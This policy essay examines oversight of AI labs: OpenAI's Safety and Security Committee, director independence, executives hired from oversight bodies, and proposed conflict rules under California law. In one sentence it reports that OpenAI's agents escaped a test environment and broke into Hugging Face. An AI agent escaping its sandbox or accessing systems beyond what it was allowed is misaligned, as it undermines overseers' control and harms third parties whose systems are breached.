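The Foundation's most direct power over management belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined. The committee reviews how the company develops and releases AI models. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

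The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. On all other issues, they must balance it against shareholders' returns and the interests of other people the company affects.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. A formal request leaves a record that someone can check later. A committee member who hoped for a job at the company could more easily hold back a question than a formal request, and nobody would notice that a delay had been avoided.

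The committee's members are part-time and depend on the company for much of their information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. But Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the company had told the committee about earlier failures of its test environments, and found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The company must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. The Foundation could use that right to get the committee more help, though the people provided might still be the company's own employees.

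### What counts as independent

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or members of management, and the board must determine that they have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment".

This definition has no list of disqualifying ties and no thresholds, which could make it stricter than the stock exchanges' tests. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Under Nasdaq's rule, their companies' payments would disqualify them only above 5% of OpenAI's revenue. Under the California agreement, a much smaller contract could disqualify a director if the board thought it might affect their judgement.

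The definition could also cover talks about a job, if the company's board knew about them and was willing to act. But a director who loses independent status keeps their seat and vote as long as enough independent directors remain.

The agreement has no look-back period, unlike the stock exchanges' rules, so a former executive could count as independent the day after leaving if the board found no remaining tie that mattered.

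The test applies only to the company's board, so it does not cover Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board. Nasdaq's tests similarly do not cover Anthropic's trustees. Kolter and Christiano are the two directors with the least stake in defending the company board's decisions, and the agreement does not require anyone to check their ties to management.

The company must also have committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, made up entirely of independent directors. This requirement could matter more if OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's power to appoint directors would probably make OpenAI a controlled company, exempt from some of the exchanges' committee rules, but the California agreement would still apply. Anthropic has put its president on its nominating committee, which OpenAI could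 not do under the agreement. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that OpenAI's three committees exist.

### The limit on dual seats

The agreements limit the overlap between the boards. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may not be a director of the company, though he can attend all its board and committee meetings as an observer. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation also had to have a second director who was not on the company's board.

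Christiano's appointment came about a month before that deadline. The Delaware version of the commitment requires only two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so the appointment satisfies it. The California version refers to a "current" Foundation director. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer would not qualify. OpenAI's own description of the commitment, under which a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, fits this narrower reading. But the purpose was presumably to have a second overseer with no seat on the company's board, and Christiano serves that purpose under either reading.

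He led the company's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He is still an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed, in one sentence in a note to its announcement, that he would recuse himself at the center from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

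### Who can enforce the agreements

Enforcement depends heavily on the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

Under the California agreement, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The agreement sets no fine or other fixed penalty for a breach. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a sale of the company or a change to its mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. Hiring a director as an executive does not require this notice.

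The attorney general's office can also meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. It could then ask whether any director was discussing a job with the company. Delaware's terms include advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might cover a director's move into a very senior post, though the published summary does not define "significant".

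Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps train the people who oversee the company.

The California agreement has no clause on a director's later employment by the company, and Delaware's published list of commitments has none either. It does require OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, which could contain a waiting period or a duty to report job talks. OpenAI has not published the details and, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), did not respond to a request for more information about safeguards for the Foundation's independence. The attorneys general settled the terms more than five months after OpenAI announced it was hiring Simo, so they had a recent example of the problem.

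### Fidji Simo's move into management

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after almost all of OpenAI's employees supported him. It then began recruiting new directors. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that Simo, then chief executive and chair of the grocery delivery company Instacart, would join the board with two others. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy.

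| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI announces that Simo is joining the nonprofit's board |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control of the company |
| 7 May 2025 | OpenAI names Simo chief executive of applications |
| 15 May 2025 | OpenAI leaves Simo off a list of the board's independent directors |
| August 2025 | Simo starts the job |
| April 2026 | Simo goes on medical leave |
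| July 2026 | Simo gives up the executive post and becomes a part-time adviser |

Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* that Simo's new division would combine the groups that built and sold OpenAI's products with those that supported its commercial operations. She would report to Altman. In OpenAI's announcement (2025), Altman told staff that he had hoped to wait a few more weeks, but a leak had forced him to announce the news early. He presented her year on the board as part of her qualifications. The announcement did not mention when the talks began, whether Simo had recused herself from any decisions, who had approved the appointment or when she would leave the board.

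The list of 15 May appeared in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. It named eight independent directors and did not explain Simo's absence. She may have left the board by then or stayed for a time without counting as independent. She was no longer a director when OpenAI described its new structure after October.

The missing date matters because the board was deciding how to reorganise OpenAI. According to the same letter, it had spent the past year considering the question and decided in May that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI announced that decision only two days before it announced Simo's job. The chief executive of a listed company is unlikely to agree to change employers in two days, so the job talks had probably begun before the board made its decision.

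A director about to join the company had a personal interest in that question, because the structure would affect how easily the company could raise money and therefore the value of any shares she received. Simo handled the conflict properly if she withdrew from discussions of the structure once talks about her joining the company began. Otherwise, she was helping to decide how much power a charity should have over her future employer.

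Nothing in the decision suggests that she favoured management. The board rejected the plan management had been preparing for months, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. But the attorneys general had pushed for that result, so it is weak evidence of any one director's views.

Altman's part in the hiring raises a separate problem, because a chief executive who can offer directors senior jobs may gain influence over the people who can dismiss him, even if he never intends to. Simo joined the board less than four months after the previous board dismissed Altman, and deciding whether to keep him was among her most important responsibilities.

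According to Wikipedia, OpenAI's older rules, in place from 2019, barred a majority of the nonprofit's directors from holding a financial stake in the for-profit arm, and directors who did hold one could not take part in certain votes. These rules would not have dealt with a director who was still discussing a job at the company, because that person might not have any shares yet.

There were good business reasons to choose Simo. She had led the Facebook app and taken Instacart through its stock market listing in 2023, and Altman had watched her work as a director for a year. Her departure also did less damage to the nonprofit's board than Cuéllar's did to Anthropic's Trust, because the board still had nine directors, counting Altman, while the Trust had three trustees left. But OpenAI could still have published the date of the first conversation about the job.

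Simo's time as an executive was short. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported in April that she was taking several weeks of medical leave. In July she moved to the advisory role because her recovery was taking longer than she expected. The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* found no indication of a dispute.

A former executive in this position could in principle return to the company's board. The California agreement would not require a wait, and someone who only advises the company may not count as an employee. The board would have to decide whether any fees or loyalty to former colleagues could compromise the person's judgement.

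### Holden Karnofsky and a job at a rival

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an OpenAI director from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

OpenAI's management did not offer him this job, so the main concern is the confidential knowledge he might have taken with him. But most of what a director knew about OpenAI's plans in 2021 would have been of little use by 2025. A ban on OpenAI hiring its own former directors would not have affected him. His marriage is a lasting tie to Anthropic's management, and an independence test for relatives would address it better than a waiting period.

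### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts from its social networks or leave them up. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations. The Oversight Board cannot appoint or dismiss Meta's directors or executives, and it is separate from the corporate board that Dina Powell McCormick left to join the company's management.

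Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Under the 2019 charter, the trustees formally appoint members for up to three three-year terms. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Meta therefore cannot simply dismiss a member whose rulings it dislikes, but members could still hope to be rewarded for favorable rulings.

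The charter bars members from having actual or perceived conflicts of interest that could compromise their independent judgement. The word "perceived" makes this stricter than the definition in OpenAI's agreement with California. A member who was discussing a job at Meta would appear to have a conflict even if colleagues were certain the discussions had not affected any ruling. But the clause covers only current members, so it would not, on its own, stop someone from resigning from the Oversight Board and then joining Meta.

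The risk is smaller than at OpenAI or Anthropic because a member of the Oversight Board has no say over who runs Meta, and a favourable ruling on one post helps management much less than a friendly director would. But a pattern of leniency would be hard to detect. The Board publishes its reasoning without naming the panel members who decided each case, so outsiders cannot compare how a member ruled before and after the company approached that member about a job.

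Pamela Karlan, a law professor and one of the first members of Meta's Oversight Board, left in 2021 for the US Justice Department. Meta did not control her new job, just as Anthropic did not control the government post that Christiano left its Trust to take.

### What the published rules cover

| Matter | OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general | Charter of Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
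| Conflicts while in office | Most company directors must be independent, but there is no such test for the Foundation's board | Members may not have actual or perceived conflicts |
| Who acts on a conflict | The company's board decides who is independent | The trustees can remove members who break the code of conduct |
| Seats on both bodies | At least two Foundation directors must stay off the company's board | The charter bars conflicts in general terms |
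| A later job with the company | No clause | The conflict clause covers serving members |
| Outside enforcement | The attorneys general, with disputes going to a California court | The trustees, whose trust Meta funds |

OpenAI's terms separate the overseers' formal positions better than Meta's do, and they have a public enforcer. Meta's charter bans conflicts of interest more broadly, which suits a body that works like a court. OpenAI's agreements contain no equivalent of the ban on equity for Anthropic's trustees.

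Under the published agreements, OpenAI could hire another director the way it hired Simo. The director could discuss the job while still helping to oversee the chief executive, if the company's unpublished conflict policy allowed it. Once the director joined management, the company's board would have to stop counting them as independent. California's attorney general could ask about the talks at the next quarterly meeting, but by then the director might have held the new job for weeks.

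## What rules would keep an AI lab's oversight body independent

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that bars an overseer from discussing a job with management while still voting on its affairs. Outside commentators have mostly asked how much power the overseers have. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, for example, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit. Nobody appears to have published a full set of conflict rules for the people who oversee an AI company.

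Conflict rules for an AI lab's oversight body have to borrow from the rules for auditors, officials and charities. Those rules have a track record in their own fields, but the case for applying them to an AI company rests on inference, as does any time limit chosen for one. Anthropic said in 2023 that the law lets a public benefit corporation's directors weigh the public interest but does not align their incentives with it, and that it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. The same reasoning applies to the trustees' own incentives, which supports trying to write conflict rules for them.

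### While the job talks last

An oversight body could require members to report every approach from management about paid work, in writing and within one working day, regardless of how they replied. This is stricter than the US federal rules and closer to the standard for audit staff. Executives who make such an approach should have to report it too. Both people would then have to stay silent to keep the talks secret, and each would know that the other might report them.

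Giving notice takes little effort, and most of the other rules depend on the date the notice records. Members might have to report some remarks that were merely friendly, but a one-line email would be enough.

A member who gives any answer except a refusal when approached about a management job at the company should stop attending meetings and receiving papers, and should have thirty days to end the talks or resign. The European Ombudsman's criticism of the European Banking Authority supports cutting off papers at once. The case for suspending the member from all oversight work is an inference: AI overseers supervise only one company, so all their work concerns the potential employer.

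Suspending a trustee would leave a body as small as Anthropic's Trust short of members, so the Trust could keep a list of stand-ins. Former trustees who left at the end of their terms are obvious candidates. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, whose terms ended in January 2026, already knew the Trust's work and could have stood in that spring, provided they held no shares in the company.

### A one-year wait

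For a year after losing access to votes and papers, a former member should not be allowed to work for the company, advise it for pay or sign a contract to do either later. The ban on signing follows the European ruling on the Finnish auditor and stops the company from promising to hold the job open.

American auditors and senior bank examiners face waits of about a year, while European auditors of listed companies wait two. One year suits Anthropic's Trust because trustees serve one-year terms, so each of the former member's colleagues would come up for renewal during the wait. AI companies also replace their models within months, so technical and commercial secrets quickly become outdated. A company can seldom leave an urgent post empty for a year, so the offer would often lapse.

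A two-year wait would deter more than a one-year wait, as in the hypothetical example of an executive job, but it would also keep a useful person out of the job for longer. The case for two years is stronger when members serve for many years, because a former member's friends would still be on the body after one year.

Someone outside both the company and the body, such as a retired judge named in advance, could have the power to shorten the waiting period. That person would apply the test used for bank examiners, which is whether an early move would damage oversight. The company's need for the member should not count, because a company can always claim to need someone it wants to hire.

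### Old votes, public dates and private conversations

Whenever a member joins management, the remaining members should review the past year's votes, as the Pentagon reviewed contracts after Darleen Druyun's conviction. Making this review routine would keep it from looking like an accusation.

The reviewers should include someone who took no part in the original votes. Christopher Stubbs, who joined Anthropic's Trust in October 2026, meets that condition. According to Kahn, the other trustees are Neil Shah, Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine. All three served with Cuéllar, though Bernanke only briefly.

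When it announces the appointment, the company should also publish a short record of when the first conversation took place, who started it, when the member withdrew, who approved the hire and what it pays, including shares. Anyone tempted to let the talks drag on would then know that the dates would become public. British authorities publish their advice on former ministers' jobs, and loops has called for Anthropic's governance agreements to be public. Requiring a timeline for each hire is an inference from those examples.

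Executives may fairly object to disclosing exact salaries, since nobody else's pay negotiations are public, but a range would usually be enough. Talks that fail should stay private, because publishing them would give members a reason to hide them from their colleagues. The oversight body should also publish its own rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that a trust agreement could leave the trustees weak even if its drafters did not intend this, and outsiders cannot check for that while the text is secret.

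For the first year in the new job, the former member should not discuss the body's decisions privately with its members. This rule is adapted from the contact bans for American officials, but it should also bind the sitting members. It would barely affect Cuéllar's work, which is mainly with governments. But Simo ran OpenAI's products, and the board would have needed to question her about them, so the rule should allow formal briefings with other people present and minutes taken.

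### Replacing the member, and the money

Management should have no part in choosing the successor of a member it has hired. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei's committee receives advance notice, which lets her comment on who will replace a trustee she has just hired. At OpenAI, the equivalent rule would keep Sam Altman out of the vote on a new Foundation director. Excluding management altogether is an inference, because English and American charity rules focus on the departing trustee.

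The company may have legitimate concerns about a candidate, such as a security problem or a business tie that the trustees have missed. It could put these in writing after the trustees have drawn up a shortlist, and the trustees could keep the letter with their minutes. The trustees should also have a deadline for filling the seat, perhaps ninety days, after which a stand-in serves until they agree on a candidate.

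Making members forfeit their trustee pay if they join the company would do very little to discourage leniency. In the invented example, the job was worth an extra $4 million and leniency raised the chance of getting it by five percentage points, an expected gain of $200,000. If the overseer had to return $100,000 in fees on taking the job, the expected gain would fall by 5% of that sum, to $195,000. The forfeiture would have to exceed $2.4 million to bring the gain below $80,000, the cost the overseer assigned to leniency. Trustee fees are unlikely to come near that figure, and California law may void the penalty anyway.

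A limit on shares would have more effect. If $3 million of the $4 million came from company shares, giving former overseers no shares would reduce the job's extra value to $1 million and the gain from leniency to $50,000. No published author seems to have suggested this for an AI company, but it extends the existing ban on equity for Anthropic's trustees. The company could make up for the lost shares with a higher salary, which is another reason to publish the pay.

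### The rules applied to Cuéllar and Simo

The table assumes each member left the oversight body on the day the company announced their new job. It replaces the forfeiture of trustee pay with the limit on shares.

| Rule | Cuéllar, 2026 | Simo, 2025 | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice to the other trustees after the first approach | Written notice to the nonprofit's board, from Altman as well if he made the approach | When the talks began, who started them and whom they told |
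| Suspension | No votes or papers once he showed interest | No part in the May decision on OpenAI's structure if talks had begun | Whether either withdrew, and from what |
| One-year wait | No start before 4 August 2027 | No start before 7 May 2026 | The exact dates they left, and whether unpublished rules set a wait |
| Review of votes | The choice of directors and trustees, and the seat Jay Kreps left | The decision to keep the nonprofit in control | How each of them voted |
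| Publication | A timeline, the approvals, and pay including shares | The same | Almost all of it |
| Contact ban | No private talks with trustees about the Trust's decisions | Formal briefings to the board only | Whether either company set any limits |
| Successor | A choice by 2 November 2026, without Daniela Amodei | A choice without Altman | What part management played |
| Limit on shares | No shares for the new job | No shares for the new job | What each of them received |

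Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, 26 days before it named Cuéllar to his new post. If the talks with Cuéllar about that post lasted a month or more, the suspension rule would have kept him out of at least the end of Bernanke's selection.

Simo's wait would have ended in May 2026, so OpenAI would have gone without her for all of the roughly eight months she worked there, from August 2025 until her medical leave in April 2026. Anthropic would have gone without Cuéllar during its stock market listing and a period of tension with the US government.

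### California's ban on restraints

A waiting period raises more problems under California employment law than notice, suspension or publication, because it limits a person's next job. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, enacted in 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions for cases such as the sale of a business. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that most other states enforce an employee's promise not to compete if its length and geographic area are reasonable.

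Both AI companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Delaware corporation with a San Francisco address, so Delaware law governs the company's internal governance, while California law probably governs whom it may employ.

The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, had promised that for eighteen months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had recently served. The California Supreme Court held the promise void and rejected the firm's argument for an exception for narrow restraints that leave most of a profession open.

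California's legislature wrote that decision into section 16600 in 2023, as Horvitz & Levy's *Legislature codifies Supreme Court opinion on noncompete agreements* (2023) reports. The section now voids any employment noncompete, "no matter how narrowly tailored," unless an exception applies. Under section 16600.5, a void restraint is unenforceable wherever the parties signed it, so a trust cannot safely avoid the problem by choosing Delaware law. An employer that tries also risks a penalty, since public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the related section 16600.1, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company.

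### Three ways to write a waiting period

In the simplest version, each trustee promises on taking office not to join the company for a year after leaving the Trust. A court might be more willing to enforce this promise than an ordinary noncompete, because the Trust does not compete with the company and the former trustee could work for any other employer. The promise is also meant to protect the trustee's judgement while in office rather than a business's market share.

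But section 16600 never mentions competition, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that it could apply to a clause that was not a noncompete. Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California* quotes the decision, which concerned a settlement that barred an emergency doctor named Golden from working for his former medical group again. In 2018 the same court struck the clause down, largely because it also covered hospitals where the group only held contracts or might later acquire an interest. A promise about one company is narrower, which helps, but narrowness is a weak defence after *Edwards*, so anyone drafting a trust agreement should assume that the promise will fail.

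Alternatively, the company could promise the Trust not to hire recent trustees. In *VL Systems v. Unisen*, a California Court of Appeal case about a promise of this kind, a customer of a computer consultancy had agreed not to hire any of the consultancy's employees for twelve months after their contract ended. The customer then hired an employee who had never worked on its project and had joined the consultancy only after they signed the contract. The consultancy won damages at trial, but the appeals court reversed the judgment because the promise covered so many people with no connection to the customer.

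Weintraub's *Can A Company Go Too Far* (2007) notes that the court suggested a narrower clause might be valid if it covered only employees who had worked for the customer. A promise not to hire former trustees would fit that description well, since it would cover only a handful of people, all of whom had overseen the company.

The law has since become less favorable to such promises. Subsection (c), quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, also applies the ban when the person restrained is not a party to the contract. A trustee is in that position when the company promises the Trust not to hire them.

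The Trust's one good reply would be that California's courts spent more than a century reading section 16600 in the same way as the state's main antitrust law, which usually forbids only unreasonable restraints. *A Tale of Two Statutes*, by Perry and Howell, describes this history. The California Supreme Court partly accepted that view in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), applying a test of reasonableness to restraints between businesses but keeping the strict rule for promises that stop people from working after they leave a job. A promise from company to Trust has features of both kinds of restraint, so it is hard to predict whether a court would enforce it.

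A clause in the company's charter is most likely to work. It could bar anyone who has been a trustee in the past year from being an officer. Delaware lets companies decide how they choose their officers, and courts elsewhere normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs. The clause would set a qualification for officers, as some companies do for directors, and would not require the trustee to promise anything.

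A charter clause that bars former trustees from becoming officers could still fail in court. Delaware judges describe a charter as a contract between a company and its shareholders, so a California court could conclude that the clause is a no-hire agreement in another form. That argument would be stronger if the clause also covered junior staff and consultants. Limiting it to officers is safer but leaves a gap, because the company could hire a former trustee as an "adviser" for a year and then promote them. Disclosing any paid work the company gives former trustees would at least expose this.

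| Form | Who is bound | Main weakness | Likely to hold in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise by the trustee | The former trustee | The wording of section 16600 and the *Edwards* decision | Probably not |
| Promise by the company not to hire | The company | Subsection (c), which covers people outside the contract | Uncertain |
| Charter clause on who can be an officer | The company and its board | A court could treat the charter as a contract | Probably, if it covers officers only |

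These are predictions, because California's courts do not seem to have ruled on any of the three forms of waiting period for a mission trustee.

The smaller rules vary in the same way. CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited* explains that section 16600 also voids penalties for taking a job with a competitor, unless the penalties are needed to protect trade secrets. In 1965 the California Supreme Court refused to let a company cancel a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. A trustee who had to return fees on joining the company could make a similar argument. The limit on shares is safer because it sets the terms of the new job without taking away anything already earned.

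The contact ban also carries some legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Court Limits Use of Employee Non-Solicitation Agreements* (2018) describes *AMN v. Aya*, in which a staffing company had barred its recruiters from luring away its nurses for at least a year after the recruiters left. The appeals court held the ban void. However, that ban restricted the recruiters in their profession, which a ban on lobbying four or five trustees would not do. Placing the ban on the sitting trustees instead of the former member avoids the question.

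### Who could enforce the rules

The remaining members can enforce notice and suspension by withholding papers and refusing to count a vote. They are less suited to enforcing a waiting period against a friend whom the executives want to hire. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left after he returned to OpenAI in 2023. A dispute over one hire would be much smaller, but a trust might still avoid it. An automatic rule helps because the members don't have to decide whether to confront the executives.

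If the charter required a waiting period before former Trust members could become officers, stockholders could enforce it in court. Delaware law lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an officer validly holds the post. Anthropic's Trust is a stockholder through its Class T share, and since the November listing, so is anyone who buys an ordinary share. The court would only have to compare the date someone left the Trust with the date of their appointment. This is another reason to apply the clause specifically to officers.

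Breaches of the trust agreement are harder for the public to challenge. According to the designers' explanation, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough. But the company would have little reason to complain that a trustee had joined it too soon. A better agreement would also let an outsider with no shares, such as the retired judge who decides on waivers, bring a claim.

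A conflict rule should also be hard for the people it restricts to repeal. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so a clause that an ordinary shareholder vote could repeal would last only as long as they supported it. The clause could instead have the protection that the company's pre-listing charter gave the Trust's special shares. By loops's reading, converting those shares into ordinary ones required both the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes. Any repeal should also take effect only after a year, so that trustees and executives could not remove the clause for a hire already under discussion.

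OpenAI has a stronger outside enforcer in California's attorney general, who could ask the company to add notice, suspension and a waiting period to their 2025 agreement. A director could still challenge the waiting period under section 16600 because it would be part of a contract, though it would be odd for the state to argue that its own clause was void. The attorney general's authority over Anthropic is less clear because its Trust is, according to published descriptions, a purpose trust rather than a charity.

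Nasdaq could apply such rules to Anthropic by changing its exemption for controlled companies. When the controller is a mission oversight body, the exchange could grant the exemption only if the body's members pass the tests for independent directors and report any job talks with the company. The SEC would have to approve the change. Nasdaq could threaten to delist a company that broke the rules, but delisting is such a severe penalty for one early appointment that the threat might not be credible. Mandatory disclosure would be easier to enforce.

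Only legislation would completely remove the doubt about section 16600, because the section voids contracts, not statutes. California could add an exception for mission oversight bodies. Congress could go further and ban early moves into company management, much as it did for senior bank examiners after the Riggs affair.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Nothing announced in Washington so far deals with overseers who join management. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

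A conflict rule would fit naturally in those standards. The outside auditors will face a similar problem, since the companies they examine are among the best-paying employers in their field. Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act will not help, because it covers financial audits, not AI safety audits. The standards could require auditors and members of oversight bodies to report job talks and stop their oversight work until the talks end. But because the standards would be part of a voluntary accord, they would bind the companies only to the extent that the companies and the administration wanted.

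Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December, all three would let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Their main provisions concern what the models can do and do not address who sits on a company's oversight body. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules, so California could still act.

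The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If they were federal employees, existing rules on job negotiations and later contacts would cover them but would not stop them from joining the company the week after they resigned. Congress could copy the one-year bar on bank examiners into the bill and extend it to members of mission oversight bodies. This would resolve the section 16600 problem nationwide.

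### The case against strict rules

Few people understand advanced AI, government and corporate power well enough to oversee one of these companies, and the companies want to hire many of them. A strict rule makes specialists choose between two useful roles before they know which will suit them, so some will refuse the seat. The study of American state legislatures suggests this danger is real. A trust left with people who have no prospect of an industry job might be more independent but much less able to understand what the engineers tell it.

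A waiting period may also lead the company to hire a worse executive. A former trustee has spent months thinking about the public interest and may resist a reckless plan from inside management. If the company instead hires a lobbyist who has never thought about the mission, the waiting period has protected the Trust's reputation but made the company more dangerous. Because AI develops so quickly, a year's delay could also cover the months when the former trustee would have mattered most.

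Strict rules can also weaken the body directly, because suspension and resignation each remove a vote. A body that loses a member for showing interest in a management job may end up weaker than one that tolerates a mild conflict for a few weeks.

These are serious objections, but they apply mostly to the waiting period. Having to report a telephone call would not deter many good candidates, and publishing a date would not keep anyone out of a job. Even the wait would rarely matter, because of the nine people who have served on Anthropic's Trust since 2023, one has joined the company. Delaying one appointment in three years would be a modest burden on an employer of that size unless the appointment was unusually important, in which case the outside judge could shorten the wait.

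The shortage of qualified people is also a reason for a waiting period. If few people can do a trustee's job, losing one to the company after half a year does the Trust more harm. Anthropic could have hired Cuéllar in January 2026, before the Trust appointed him, and a waiting period would have given both sides a reason to decide then which role he should have. They may not have known then that the company would need a global affairs chief. But a company that had to wait a year to hire a trustee would probably search more widely, and the trustee would be more likely to serve out the term.

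The company can find mission-minded executives outside its oversight body, and a former trustee's commitment should survive a year of other work. The claim that a particular person will do more good in management is also very hard to check. Executives can sincerely make it about anyone they like working with, including a trustee who has been easy on them.

The best reason to be careful with suspension is that it leaves seats vacant, but stand-ins solve most of this problem. An oversight body should name them before it adopts the thirty-day rule. Otherwise, executives could use job talks to sideline a critic.
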